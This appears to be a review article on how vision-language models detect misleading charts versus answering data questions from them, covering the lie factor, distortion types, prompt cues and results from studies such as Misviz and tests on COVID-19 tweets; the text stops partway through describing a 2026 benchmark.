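# Detecting a misleading chart versus answering questions from it: how the task changes what vision-language models get wrong

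## Misleading charts and the two kinds of question

A misleading chart leads readers to a wrong conclusion, either through its design or through the reasoning it encourages. Critics have collected examples at least since Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954). People now also ask vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, what charts show. Researchers have tested VLMs on misleading charts either by asking whether a chart is misleading or by asking about its data and checking whether its design leads the model to a wrong answer.

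For example, a bar chart shows 100 on the left and 115 on the right, with a vertical axis that starts at 90. The left bar rises 10 units above the baseline and the right bar rises 25, so the right bar is two and a half times as tall even though its value is 15% larger. The feature that misleads, here the cut-off axis, is the distortion. The clean chart shows the same two numbers on an axis that starts at zero.

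Edward Tufte, the American statistician who wrote *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983), proposed a measure of such exaggeration, the lie factor. datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* gives the definition: the size of the effect shown in the graphic, divided by the size of the effect in the data. The bars grow from 10 to 25 units, a rise of 150%, while the data rise by 15%:

lie factor = 150% / 15% = 10

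A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. Tufte's example, a newspaper graphic of American fuel-economy standards, has a lie factor of 14.8, because the standard rose by 53% and the graphic showed a rise of 783%. For two bars on a truncated axis that starts at *b*, the lie factor is *v* / (*v* − *b*), where *v* is the value of the left bar, regardless of the value of the right bar. If the left bar's value is 100, starting the axis at 50 gives a lie factor of 2, and starting it at 99 gives 100.

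The lie factor depends on how one measures change. Lebedev (2001), in *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, argued on Tufte's website that one should divide growth ratios, not percentage changes. By his method, the two-bar chart scores 2.5 / 1.15, or about 2.2, and the fuel-economy graphic drops from 14.8 to 5.78. A commenter replied that Tufte invented the measure and may define its terms. That is fair, but it leaves the lie factor poorly suited to comparing one kind of distortion with another. Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformed by Visualization*, also note that Tufte's rule does not cover an inverted axis and that a valid logarithmic scale violates it.

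An axis that starts above zero is not always misleading. Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox* quotes Tufte's advice that a time series should have a baseline that shows the data, wherever zero lies. An axis with too wide a range can also mislead. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chart of global temperature with an axis so wide that the warming looks nearly flat. A model that objects to every non-zero baseline will therefore raise false alarms, calling clean charts misleading or reporting distortions that are not there.

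### Two questions about one chart

A detection question is about whether a chart is misleading and, if so, how. For the two-bar chart, a good answer is that the axis starts at 90, which makes the gap between the bars look far larger than it is. A data question is about the values themselves, such as "By what percentage does the right-hand value exceed the left-hand one?" There are three possible kinds of answer to this question.

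- "15%" is correct.
- "150%", or "it is two and a half times as large", is the misled answer, the particular error that the distortion suggests. It follows from comparing the heights of the bars.
- "5%" is wrong in some other way. Perhaps the model took the right-hand value for 105.

Scoring has to distinguish between the two wrong answers, 5% and 150%. A model that answers 5% has misread the chart, but not because of the truncated axis, and it may well make the same mistake on the clean chart. A paired test, which asks the same question about the clean and misleading versions, can reveal the difference. If the model answers 5% both times, it has a general difficulty with bar charts. If it answers 15% on the clean chart and 150% on the misleading one, the distortion caused the error.

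The two questions also differ in how certain the right answer is. The 15% can be calculated from the numbers, but whether a chart is misleading is partly a matter of judgement, and people disagree about it. In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023), four annotators rated the deceptiveness of 400 tweets containing COVID-19 charts on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.243, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it only to 0.351, and Krippendorff recommends discarding results below 0.667. Annotators would presumably agree more about a two-bar chart with a cut axis than about charts from a bitter political argument. Still, a low score on detection questions may partly reflect disputable labels, a problem that data questions with computed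 answers largely avoid.

### Distortions in the design

Lo and colleagues examined 6,500 images from search engines and social media and sorted the faults they found into 74 types. The types that matter here give the reader a wrong message. Others, such as missing axis titles or units, only confuse the reader and convey no message. Test sets for VLMs often use a small selection of the misleading types. Misviz, a collection of 2,604 real charts by Tonglet and colleagues, uses twelve, and *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) uses eight.

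Several distortions involve the axes. A truncated axis starts above zero, which makes the differences between bars look larger. An inverted axis runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, so a rise looks like a fall. In one Misviz chart, enrolment under the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law, appears to shrink while it is growing. Dual axes give two series separate scales on the same plot, which can suggest a false correlation or hide a gap between them. A manipulated aspect ratio stretches or squashes the plot, which makes a line look steeper or flatter.

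Other distortions come from the shapes and colours that represent the data. A 3D projection makes the front slices of a pie look larger and the back slices smaller. Scaling bubbles by radius exaggerates differences because readers compare areas. If two values are 100 and 115, the larger bubble covers 32% more area, although its value is only 15% higher. An unsuitable encoding uses the wrong chart type for the data, such as a line through unordered categories, which implies a trend. Unsuitable colours obscure the link between shade and value, as when the shades on a map follow no order or look too much alike.

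Mahbub and colleagues (2025) call a line drawn through categories "inappropriate continuous encoding". The longer follow-up, *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026), lists the same fault under "inappropriate categorical encoding", so this label needs care when comparing results.

### Reasoning errors, where the drawing is sound

A chart can also mislead even when it is drawn correctly. Lisnic and colleagues separate violations of design guidelines from reasoning errors. In cherry-picking, the best-known reasoning error, the conclusion fits the evidence shown but would probably not hold with more representative evidence. In one of their examples, a Twitter user compared American COVID-19 case curves for the summers of 2020 and 2021, saw more cases in August 2021, and concluded that the vaccination campaign had failed. The user had left out the large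 fall in cases during the spring of 2021. The axes exaggerate nothing, and a chart with a lie factor of 1 can still mislead in this way.

How common each type is depends on how the charts were collected. Among the 9,958 tweets that Lisnic and colleagues coded, 12% contained a design violation, and the share was about the same with a reasoning error (11%) as without one (13%). According to a University of Utah summary (2023), 84% of the posts that interpreted the data were misleading. Lo and colleagues, by contrast, searched for charts that people had already reported as misleading. Lisnic and colleagues calculate that 57% of those had faults of design or perception and only 7% were faithful plots with a misleading message, evidently because readers report visual tricks and overlook bad arguments.

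Design violations could still be harmful despite the low figure for them. Lisnic and colleagues counted a tweet as misleading only when its text drew a faulty conclusion, so they did not count a chart with a truncated axis and an accurate caption, even though it might fool other readers.

A researcher can repair a truncated axis by redrawing the same data, which produces the clean chart that a paired test requires. A cherry-picked chart already shows its data fairly, so repairing it requires more data or a different claim. Tonglet and colleagues left reasoning errors out of Misviz because such errors deceive only in the context of a specific claim, and both papers by Mahbub and colleagues also cover only design distortions. Results from these collections therefore provide little evidence about charts like the one of the two summers.

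### What a data question can ask for

Data questions differ in what the model must take from the chart, and a distortion that ruins one answer may leave another untouched.

| The question asks for | Example | Distortions that can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A printed value | What number stands on the right bar? | Few; design distortions mostly leave the label readable |
| A magnitude | By how much does the right-hand value exceed the left-hand one? | Truncated axis, dual axes, 3D projection, bubbles scaled by radius, unsuitable colours |
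| A trend | Is the line rising or falling, and how steeply? | Inverted axis, aspect ratio, truncated axis, dual axes, unsuitable encoding |
| A decision | Should the shop stop selling the left-hand product? | Any distortion of the magnitude or trend behind the decision, and reasoning errors |

Mahbub and colleagues choose their questions in much the same way in their 2025 paper. They ask models to compare sizes on truncated bar charts, 3D pies and bubble charts, and to judge the direction and strength of a trend where they have inverted an axis or changed the aspect ratio. In the 2026 paper, one truncated chart shows the revenues of two football clubs, which differ by about 15%, close to the two-bar example. The model has to rate the difference on a seven-point scale.

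Two studies may both ask for a magnitude on a truncated axis but set tasks of very different difficulty, depending on whether the bars have printed labels. If the bars are labeled 100 and 115, a model can divide the numbers and reach 15% without using the bar heights. Without labels, it must work from the bars and tick marks, and it will give the misled answer if it fails to account for the baseline.

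Whether a truncated chart leads to a bad decision depends on how much precision the decision needs. A shopkeeper who only wants to know which product sells more can rely on the chart, since 115 is still above 100. A shopkeeper who will drop the weaker product only if the other sells at least 50% more gets the wrong answer from the bar heights, because they exaggerate a 15% difference. An inverted axis is worse, because a reader who misses it can get even the order wrong.

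### How much the prompt gives away

Anything in the prompt that suggests the chart may be misleading is a cue. The prompts in the literature range from no cue at all to full disclosure, roughly in this order:

1. A bare data question. Mahbub and colleagues tested models in this way in 2025 and found that misleading designs changed the answers of most of them.
2. A general warning before the data question, such as "This chart may be misleading."
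3. An open detection question, which asks whether the chart misleads but supplies no list of possible faults.
4. A detection question with definitions. The Misviz prompt explains the distortions that the model should look for.
5. A statement that the chart is misleading, which leaves the model to work out why.
6. A statement of the error itself.

In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) use three of these steps. They ask the model whether a chart is misleading, tell it that the chart is misleading, or tell it this and also give it the list of errors. They describe the first condition as having no warning and compare it to an unsuspecting person asking for help with a chart. But in that condition they also tell the model that the visualization "may or may not be misleading" and may contain distortions, then ask for a verdict. This is an open detection question with a warning, and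 it gives the model much more of a hint than a question from someone who only wants to know how two numbers compare.

Even a neutrally worded detection question suggests that something may be wrong with the chart. Moving from a data question without a warning to a detection question therefore changes both the task and what the model has reason to look for. If a model gives the misled answer to the data question but names the distortion when asked about it, it may have failed at first only because nothing prompted it to inspect the axis. Adding a warning to the data question would help test this explanation.

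The claim to examine is that a model can detect a misleading chart and still answer questions about its data incorrectly. In the two-bar case, a model could report that the axis starts at 90 and still give the difference as 150%. A model could also read 100 and 115 off the labels and answer 15% without noticing the axis. To establish either pattern, a researcher needs both answers from the same model about the same chart. Subtracting one study's data-question score from another study's detection score isn't enough, because the result would also reflect differences in their charts, models and scoring.

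## Detection when the prompt lists the possible distortions

Many studies of detection give the model a list of faults and ask which ones a chart contains. The list makes the answers easy to score, since the model replies with names that the researchers chose. It is also a strong cue, so a model that reports a truncated axis after reading a definition of one has matched a chart to a description.

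### From an open question to a checklist

In *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, Lo and Qu (2024) wrote nine prompts, starting with an open question and gradually adding a list of possible faults. They tested four VLMs: a vision version of GPT-4 (which they call ChatGPT), Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with seven billion parameters. These models are now several generations old, so the effects of the prompts matter more than the scores. The misleading charts came from a collection that Lo and colleagues built in 2022, with six charts for each fault. Another 24 charts, from news organisations, governments and other sources, were valid. Lo and Qu wrote the prompts using half of all the charts and tested them on the other half. The first experiment covered five faults, the second ten and the third 21. Some of these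 faults, such as a missing title or legend, confuse readers rather than mislead them.

The first prompt didn't list the possible distortions. It contained the question "Does this chart depict data truthfully or misleadingly?" and an instruction to name the issues. All four models called all 15 misleading test charts misleading. Of the 12 valid charts, ChatGPT accepted three, Copilot and LLaVA-NeXT accepted one each, and Gemini accepted none, so Gemini would have got the same score by answering "misleading" without looking at the charts.

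Lo and Qu then offered a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Copilot chose the midpoint for 21 of the 27 charts and judged the other six (22%) correctly. F1 combines recall, the share of misleading charts that a model detects, with precision, the share of its "misleading" verdicts that are correct. Copilot still received a perfect F1 score of 1.00, evidently because the calculation left out the neutral answers.

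The third prompt was the first to include the list. It contained a few factual questions, such as whether the chart has a title and whether the axis starts at zero, followed by five guidelines for the model to check. ChatGPT got 18 of 27 verdicts right, the same as with the first prompt, but it named the annotated fault in 14 of the 15 misleading charts, up from seven. Gemini went from seven to ten and LLaVA-NeXT from two to three, while Copilot stayed at nine.

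Three of the 15 charts lacked a title, and no model seems to have objected to this until the prompt mentioned titles, which explains part of ChatGPT's gain. Lo and Qu also changed the scoring when they added the list, from a keyword search to an exact match with the names on it. Still, missing titles account for at most three of the seven extra charts, so the list probably helped with other faults too.

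In the second experiment, more elaborate prompts reduced false alarms but made ChatGPT miss more misleading charts. Given only a checklist of ten faults, it caught 25 of the 30 misleading charts and raised false alarms on six of the 12 valid ones. When Lo and Qu added factual questions and split the prompt into three rounds, it caught 16 misleading charts and raised one false alarm.

In the three-round version, ChatGPT listed the annotated fault for 26 of the 30 misleading charts, but was scored as catching only 16 of the 30. This is because the model had to grade each fault as major, minor or potential, and Lo and Qu counted a verdict as "misleading" only if it included a major fault. On at least ten charts, ChatGPT named the right fault but graded nothing as major. Those grades need not be errors, since nine of the 30 charts represented missing titles, axis titles or legends, which a sensible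 reader might call minor.

Most of this is hard to see from the F1 scores. Because 30 of the 42 test charts were misleading, a model that always answers "misleading" gets an F1 of 0.83. ChatGPT's best score was 0.82. Only Copilot, with the checklist alone, did better than always answering "misleading", with an F1 of 0.86.

ChatGPT also answered 88% of the factual questions correctly in the three-round version. These questions cover the chart's type, axes, scale and encoding. None requires reading or comparing the plotted values, so they can't show whether a model that detected a truncated axis would have compared the bars correctly.

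When Lo and Qu tested for 21 faults, the prompts grew so long that they replaced the single prompt with a conversation and generated the questions during it. They report that longer prompts and answers degraded performance. Tonglet and colleagues summarise the study as showing that accuracy fell as the prompt included more types of fault. The length of the list may not be the only cause, because charts were also added to the test with each new fault.

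In *Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?*, Alexander, Nanda and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on many more charts, in four experiments with increasing guidance. The charts came from tweets that Lisnic and colleagues had labelled, with 888 instances of reasoning errors and 730 of design violations. The models detected misleading charts with moderate accuracy when the prompt gave no definitions, and did notably better when it included them.

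### Catching a chart and naming its fault

Tonglet and colleagues built Misviz partly because earlier test sets were small or hard to obtain. Of its 2,604 real charts, 1,791 are misleading and come from Lo and colleagues' collection, the website WTF Visualizations and the Reddit forum r/dataisugly. The rest are clean charts from another Reddit forum, r/dataisbeautiful. Crowdworkers with doctorates labelled the r/dataisugly charts and checked the clean ones. Their agreement was 0.53 for naming distortions and 0.78 for confirming that a chart was clean, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is read like Krippendorff's alpha.

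The clean and misleading charts show different data and come from forums where people look for opposite qualities in a chart. A detector could therefore score fairly well by recognising polished graphics, without finding any distortion.

Tonglet and colleagues also generated 57,665 synthetic charts with the plotting library Matplotlib, using real tables from the website Our World in Data. Each chart has at most one distortion. The labels are more certain than those from crowdworkers because the researchers' own code introduced the distortions.

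They gave nine VLMs a prompt that defines the twelve distortions and asks the model to name up to three of them or answer "no misleader". They compared these models with a linter, a program that checks charts against fixed rules. The linter covers six distortions and detects them from the axis ticks, for example by checking whether a vertical axis starts above zero. They also trained image classifiers on the synthetic charts, and one of these classifiers also receives a table of the ticks. They used DePlot, a model that turns charts into tables, to extract the ticks from an image.

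In the results below, accuracy, precision and recall measure only how well the detector judged whether real charts were misleading. Exact match is the share of misleading charts for which the detector named exactly the right distortions.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Exact match, real charts | Exact match, synthetic charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.5% | 86.6% | 90.1% | 58.8% | 44.3% |
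| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 84.5% | 94.3% | 53.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 76.6% | 86.5% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73.7% | 73.9% | 95.9% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.0% | 63.3% | 68.4% | 29.7% | 22.0% |
| Classifier with image and ticks | 72.8% | 74.6% | 92.0% | 12.3% | 69.5% |
| Linter with extracted ticks | 36.5% | 63.1% | 20.4% | 6.6% | 47.6% |

Always answering "misleading" would give an accuracy of about 69% on the real charts. GPT-4.1 and o3 are well above that, but the two Qwen models beat it by only a few points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite falls below it. Even the best models raise many false alarms. GPT-4.1 called about 38% of the clean charts misleading, o3 about 31% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B about 75%, as calculated from the precision, the recall and the share of misleading charts.

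High recall is also weak evidence that a model knows what is wrong with a chart. Qwen2.5-VL-32B caught 96% of the misleading charts but named the right distortions in fewer than 5% of them. For o3, the figures are 90% and 59%. Exact match is a strict measure, and Tonglet and colleagues concede that some categories overlap. For example, a time axis that runs backwards is both an inverted axis and an inappropriate item order. But o3 reaches only 67.5% even on a more lenient score that accepts incomplete answers if every distortion named is correct.

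The detectors trained or designed for synthetic charts did not transfer well to real charts. The classifier with ticks identified the distortion in 69.5% of the misleading synthetic charts but in only 12.3% of the real ones. Nearly all the synthetic charts that the linter flagged as misleading were misleading, but DePlot often failed to extract the ticks properly from real charts. High scores on charts from a single plotting library are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on charts from the web.

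Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on the real charts and 30 on the synthetic ones. In about half of each group, the model had misapplied a definition it was given. For instance, it reported dual axes because a chart had several lines, although the chart had only one vertical axis.

Many of the remaining errors came from misreading the chart. On real charts, ten of the 30 came from misjudging the size of bars or slices, which a model must compare with the printed values to tell whether they are drawn in proportion. On synthetic charts, 14 came from misreading the axis, often one with a long row of ticks. Detecting some distortions therefore depends on the same skills as answering a data question, while others, such as a 3D effect, can be recognised without reading any numbers.

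Tonglet and colleagues tested the wording of the list on two open models. When the list gave only the distortions' names, InternVL3-38B reached an exact match of 29.2%, and adding definitions lowered it to 25.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, definitions raised it from 15.7% to 23.2%. Alexander and colleagues found that definitions helped, but that may not hold for every model. All of these prompts named the twelve distortions, so the comparison does not show how the models would do without a list.

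An overall score also averages over distortions that differ in difficulty. Tonglet and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B on a large set of unlabelled images from web searches and checked ten charts for each label it gave. All ten "3D" labels were right, as were nine of the ten for uneven tick intervals. Only two of the ten "truncated axis" labels were right, and the model did no better on inverted axes. Ten charts per label is a small sample, though the contrast is large. Tonglet and colleagues also asked the model to draw boxes around the misleading parts of charts. Its boxes overlapped with the annotators' by only 13.1% (the shared area divided by the total area that the boxes cover).

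### Wrong labels on corrected charts

A misleading chart with its distortion removed is a better control for false alarms. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 2,855 misleading charts from the Misleading ChartQA benchmark and made 285 corrected charts by editing the code behind some of them. A corrected chart keeps much of the original's style, so recognising polished design helps a model little. They gave all 3,140 charts to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, making 9,420 trials.

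Seto and colleagues name and define 18 distortions in their prompt. They open by asking the model to list all the misleading elements that apply, and tell it only at the end that the list may be empty. This cues the model as much as the prompt in Misviz does, and far more than an ordinary user would. Yet they call their prompting neutral, and argue that a useful evaluator has to find faults without leading questions because ordinary users would not know which ones to ask about.

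The prompt also includes a sample answer that shows the required format and lists two distortions, "Small Size" and "Cherry Picking". On corrected charts, the most frequent wrong label was "Small Size" for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 and "Cherry Picking" for Claude. The models may have been copying the example, though this could be a coincidence. Rerunning the test with different distortion names in the sample would help settle this.

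The table shows the detection results alongside scores from a separate test of ordinary chart reading. The last two rows cover 57 combinations of a distortion and a chart type, such as an inverted axis on a line chart.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chart-reading questions answered correctly | 79.94% | 91.12% | 93.68% |
| Wrong labels on the 285 corrected charts | 250 (0.9 per chart) | 418 (1.5 per chart) | 625 (2.2 per chart) |
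| Wrong labels on the 2,855 misleading charts | 2,291 (0.8 per chart) | 4,364 (1.5 per chart) | 5,191 (1.8 per chart) |
| Combinations with a median detection score of 1 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Combinations with a median detection score of 0 | 20 | 17 | 10 |

The models attached about as many wrong labels to corrected charts as to misleading ones. These figures count labels rather than charts, so they don't show what share of the corrected charts a model called misleading. Gemini's 625 labels could be spread over nearly all of the 285 charts or concentrated on a smaller number that received many labels each.

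Some labels counted as wrong are debatable. "Small Size" means text or graphics too small to read comfortably, and Seto and colleagues accept that this depends on the viewer and the display. Correcting a chart's inverted axis doesn't enlarge its text, so a "Small Size" label on the corrected chart may be fair. The false-alarm counts therefore include both invented distortions and differences of judgment. Reporting an inverted axis that isn't there would be a much more serious error, because anyone can check the direction of an axis.

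Seto and colleagues excluded two categories, concealed uncertainty and missing data, because those charts did not look misleading without the benchmark's accompanying questions. They kept cherry-picking, although an image alone rarely shows what its author left out. All three models did badly on cherry-picked line charts, and it isn't clear that a careful person would have done better with only the image.

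### The weakest chart reader and the best detector

Claude came first of the three models at detection, although Seto and colleagues had expected it to come last because it had the lowest chart-reading score. If the result is sound, a model that reads charts better is not necessarily better at finding their faults. But the scoring affected both the chart-reading and the detection results.

The chart-reading test has 53 multiple-choice questions about the data in ordinary charts. Seto and colleagues adapted it from the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, a test developed for people, and asked each question 120 times with the options in different orders. The prompt told the models to reply with only a letter, but Claude often explained its reasoning and discussed each option in turn. The scoring script could mark such a reply wrong even when Claude had reached the right option.

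The detailed results suggest that this happened often. Claude's score for reading a value from the line chart fell from 100% with the basic prompt to zero when the researchers added one worked example. Over the whole test, its score fell from 80% to 57%, while those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 rose slightly. It is much more likely that the example changed the form of Claude's replies than that it made Claude unable to read a line chart. How much of Claude's deficit the script caused is unknown unless the replies are marked again. The detection test avoided this fault by requiring answers in JSON, a structured data format.

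Claude's lead in detection depends partly on how Seto and colleagues scored the lists. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels shared by the model's list and the correct list by the number of different labels in the two lists together:

score = shared labels / all different labels in both lists

If a chart has one distortion and the model names only that one, it scores 1. Adding one wrong label cuts the score to 1/2, and adding two cuts it to 1/3, so the scoring favours models that give short lists. Claude had a median score of 1 on 21 of the 57 combinations, far more than the other two models, but it also had the most medians of 0, with 20. Gemini rarely gave exactly the right answer, but it missed the distortion on fewer combinations than Claude. Someone who wants few false alarms would choose Claude, while someone who would rather check several doubtful warnings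 than miss a distortion might prefer Gemini.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 answered more than 90% of the ordinary chart-reading questions correctly but still attached many wrong labels in the detection test, and the marking fault does not explain their results. These results are better evidence than Claude's that a model can read ordinary charts well and still be unreliable at identifying distortions. They don't show how the models would answer data questions about the misleading charts, because Seto and colleagues used only the benchmark's images and not the data question that comes with each chart.

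## Detection when the prompt gives no list: charts from COVID-19 tweets

People who show a chart to a VLM rarely supply a list of possible faults. Mahbub and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that prompts naming types of deception assume the user already suspects one. Blasilli and Angelini gave 16 models no list of distortions and asked them whether charts from Twitter were misleading. They also asked which rhetorical techniques and intentions lay behind the misleading charts, but asked no questions about the data in the charts.

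Fifteen of the sixteen models have openly available weights, from Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano V2 VL to Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. The other is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The charts come from the 9,958 tweets that Lisnic and colleagues coded, of which 2,373 contain at least one design violation or reasoning error. Blasilli and Angelini could still retrieve 1,168 of these and added a random sample of 1,168 clean tweets. If Twitter removed the most blatant misinformation, the remaining tweets may be harder to judge than the full set. The clean tweets show different charts from the misleading ones, so this is not a paired test.

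### The first prompt

In the first condition, the model describes the chart and its caption, draws its own conclusion, and then decides whether the chart is misleading. If it judges the chart misleading, it names the rhetorical techniques that contributed or, in a second experiment, the author's likely intentions. Before asking for the verdict, Blasilli and Angelini warn the model that the chart "may or may not be misleading".

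That warning gives the model a cue in an otherwise open detection question, although the paper calls the resulting judgement unprompted. The last task adds further hints by defining five rhetorical techniques or nine intentions. The intentions include selective reporting and exploiting the reader's perceptual biases (the paper's example is a truncated axis). A model receives the whole prompt before it answers, so it has a partial list of ways to mislead.

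### The Matthews correlation coefficient

GPT-5.4 gave these verdicts in the experiment on rhetoric:

| | Model says "misleading" | Model says "not misleading" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,168 misleading tweets | 1,008 true positives (TP) | 160 false negatives (FN) |
| 1,168 clean tweets | 779 false positives (FP) | 389 true negatives (TN) |

The model caught 86% of the misleading tweets, which sounds impressive until one sees that it also flagged 67% of the clean ones. Blasilli and Angelini base their analysis on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells:

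MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the labels and −1 when every verdict is wrong. For GPT-5.4 the calculation is:

MCC = (1,008 × 389 − 779 × 160) / √(1,787 × 1,168 × 1,168 × 549) ≈ 0.231

F1 is as unhelpful here as in the tests by Lo and Qu, since always answering "misleading" would give 0.667. GPT-5.4 gets barely more, at 0.682. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has the highest accuracy of the 16 models but an F1 of only 0.558, because it flags far fewer charts, whether misleading or not.

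### Suspicion of nearly everything

In the rhetoric experiment, the MCC ranged from 0.041 for Nemotron to 0.231 for GPT-5.4, with a mean of 0.113. In the intentions experiment, it ranged from 0.042 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.211 for GPT-5.4, with a mean of 0.132. Mean accuracy was 54% for rhetoric and 55% for intentions, while a coin toss would give 50%. The table shows seven of the models in the rhetoric experiment, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published counts.

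| Model | Parameters (billions) | MCC | Accuracy | Misleading tweets flagged | Clean tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 0.231 | 59.8% | 86% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 0.215 | 60.5% | 50% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 0.156 | 56.2% | 87% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 0.142 | 53.2% | 98% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5 | 241 | 0.133 | 56.5% | 65% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 99.7% | 99% |
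| Nemotron Nano V2 VL | 12 | 0.041 | 51.6% | 82% | 79% |

Gemma flagged 2,321 of the 2,336 tweets as misleading. Most of the other models also tended strongly to answer "misleading". Maverick did not, but it missed half of the misleading tweets. GPT-5.4 and Maverick have similar MCCs but would be useful to different people, much as Gemini and Claude were in the test by Seto and colleagues.

An equal split between misleading and clean tweets also understates the share of flags that would be false alarms in practice. In the full collection, about 24% of tweets contained an error. If GPT-5.4 flagged misleading and clean tweets there at the same rates as in the equal split, only about 29% of the tweets it flagged would be misleading.

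Larger models did better, though not consistently. In the experiment on intentions, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and the MCC was 0.83. In the experiment on rhetoric, the correlation was not statistically significant, and medium-sized models had a lower mean MCC (0.078) than small ones (0.101). Blasilli and Angelini suggest that the number of active parameters, those a model uses for any one piece of text, also matters. Their results give this little support, since Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters, scored higher in both experiments than Kimi, with 32 billion. The models also differ in age, training data and developer, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of size.

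The detection question was identical in the two experiments, but some models' answers changed considerably depending on the task that followed it. InternVL3.5 flagged 52% of the clean tweets when it had to look for rhetoric and 33% when it had to look for intentions. Mistral's rate rose from 74% to 86%. Blasilli and Angelini tested only one wording per condition at each model's default temperature (the setting that controls randomness), so part of this may be chance. Either way, small differences between models in the ranking deserve little weight.

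Blasilli and Angelini also converted the models' explanations for their verdicts into numerical representations of meaning, and found that explanations for misleading and clean tweets were almost completely intermingled. The explanations grouped more by subject, such as COVID-19 figures for particular countries, than by type of error. This is consistent with models raising similar complaints about every chart, but the method is crude. Two explanations of charts about Sweden may have similar representations because both mention Sweden, even if one identifies a real fault and the other invents one.

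### Telling the model what is wrong

In the second and third conditions, Blasilli and Angelini used only the misleading tweets. They told the models in both conditions that the chart was misleading, and in the third they also named its errors. These conditions can't measure detection because the prompt already includes the answer, but they show whether the models adapt their explanation to the error.

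A good explanation of a truncated axis should concern how the chart turns numbers into positions and sizes, while a good explanation of cherry-picking should concern which data the author chose to show. The models rated, from 0 to 6, how much each rhetorical technique contributed to the misleading effect. Blasilli and Angelini measured how strongly a model's average ratings varied between types of error. The models scored roughly 0.25 to 0.54 on this measure when they were not told whether the chart was misleading, and about the same when told only that it was. When they were told the errors, their scores rose to between 0.38 and 1.01. Eleven visualisation experts who also knew the errors scored 0.910.

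Telling the models only that something was wrong therefore did not make their explanations more specific. When the prompt did not name the error, most models attributed nearly every fault to the selection of data, including faults in how the chart was drawn. The improvement in the third condition is harder to interpret, because a model can infer from a prompt that contains "truncated axis" that the fault concerns the axis, without examining the image.

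### What the labels count as misleading

A tweet in this collection can mislead even when its chart is sound. About 55% of the 9,958 tweets contained screenshots of charts or dashboards from reputable sources. Someone had annotated one of these, the Mexican government's chart of COVID-19 cases, to credit ivermectin, which has no proven benefit against the disease, for a fall in early 2021. Another user reposted a chart of annual deaths in Sweden to argue that the pandemic was exaggerated, although the figures for 2020 were incomplete. Lisnic and colleagues found one of seven reasoning errors in 95% of the posts that were sceptical about COVID-19. A model judging such a tweet has to assess the argument, sometimes using facts that are in neither the chart nor the caption.

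Other tweets in the misleading half contain a design violation but no reasoning error. Blasilli and Angelini count a tweet as misleading if it contains either one, so a chart with two vertical axes qualifies even when its caption is accurate. Based on the shares that Lisnic and colleagues published, roughly half of the 2,373 tweets contain a reasoning error and the rest only a design violation. A model that accepts a harmless dual-axis chart is therefore marked wrong.

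Disputable labels probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, without accounting for most of the shortfall. The annotators who rated the deceptiveness of 400 of these tweets agreed only weakly, so some disagreement between models and labels is inevitable. But random errors alone would have to be very common to explain the results. If a proportion *e* of the labels in each half of a balanced set were wrong, a perfect detector would have an MCC of 1 − 2*e*. It would still score 0.70 with 15% of the labels wrong, and would fall to GPT-5.4's 0.231 only if about 38% were wrong.

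Blasilli and Angelini do not report detection rates for each type of error, but they repeated the experiments on 130 charts from VisLies, an annual event where visualisation researchers show deceptive charts. Most of these charts have drawing faults, such as truncated axes and 3D effects. In the experiment on rhetoric, GPT-5.4 flagged 92% of them, compared with 86% of the misleading tweets, while InternVL3.5 flagged only about 30%, compared with 65% of the tweets. Blasilli and Angelini attribute GPT-5.4's result to correct detection rather than indiscriminate labelling. However, the VisLies set contains no clean charts, and GPT-5.4 might well have flagged many of them, since it flagged two thirds of the clean tweets.

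### Errors in the drawing and errors in the caption

Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, separated design errors from reasoning errors. Their benchmark has 3,015 pairs of a chart and a caption. In 1,110 pairs only the chart is misleading, in 793 only the caption is, in 501 both are, and in 611 neither is. They asked eight models two questions about each pair, one with definitions of seven design errors and one with definitions of seven reasoning errors, and the models could answer "None" to either. Because these prompts listed the possible errors, the scores are not comparable with those from the open question.

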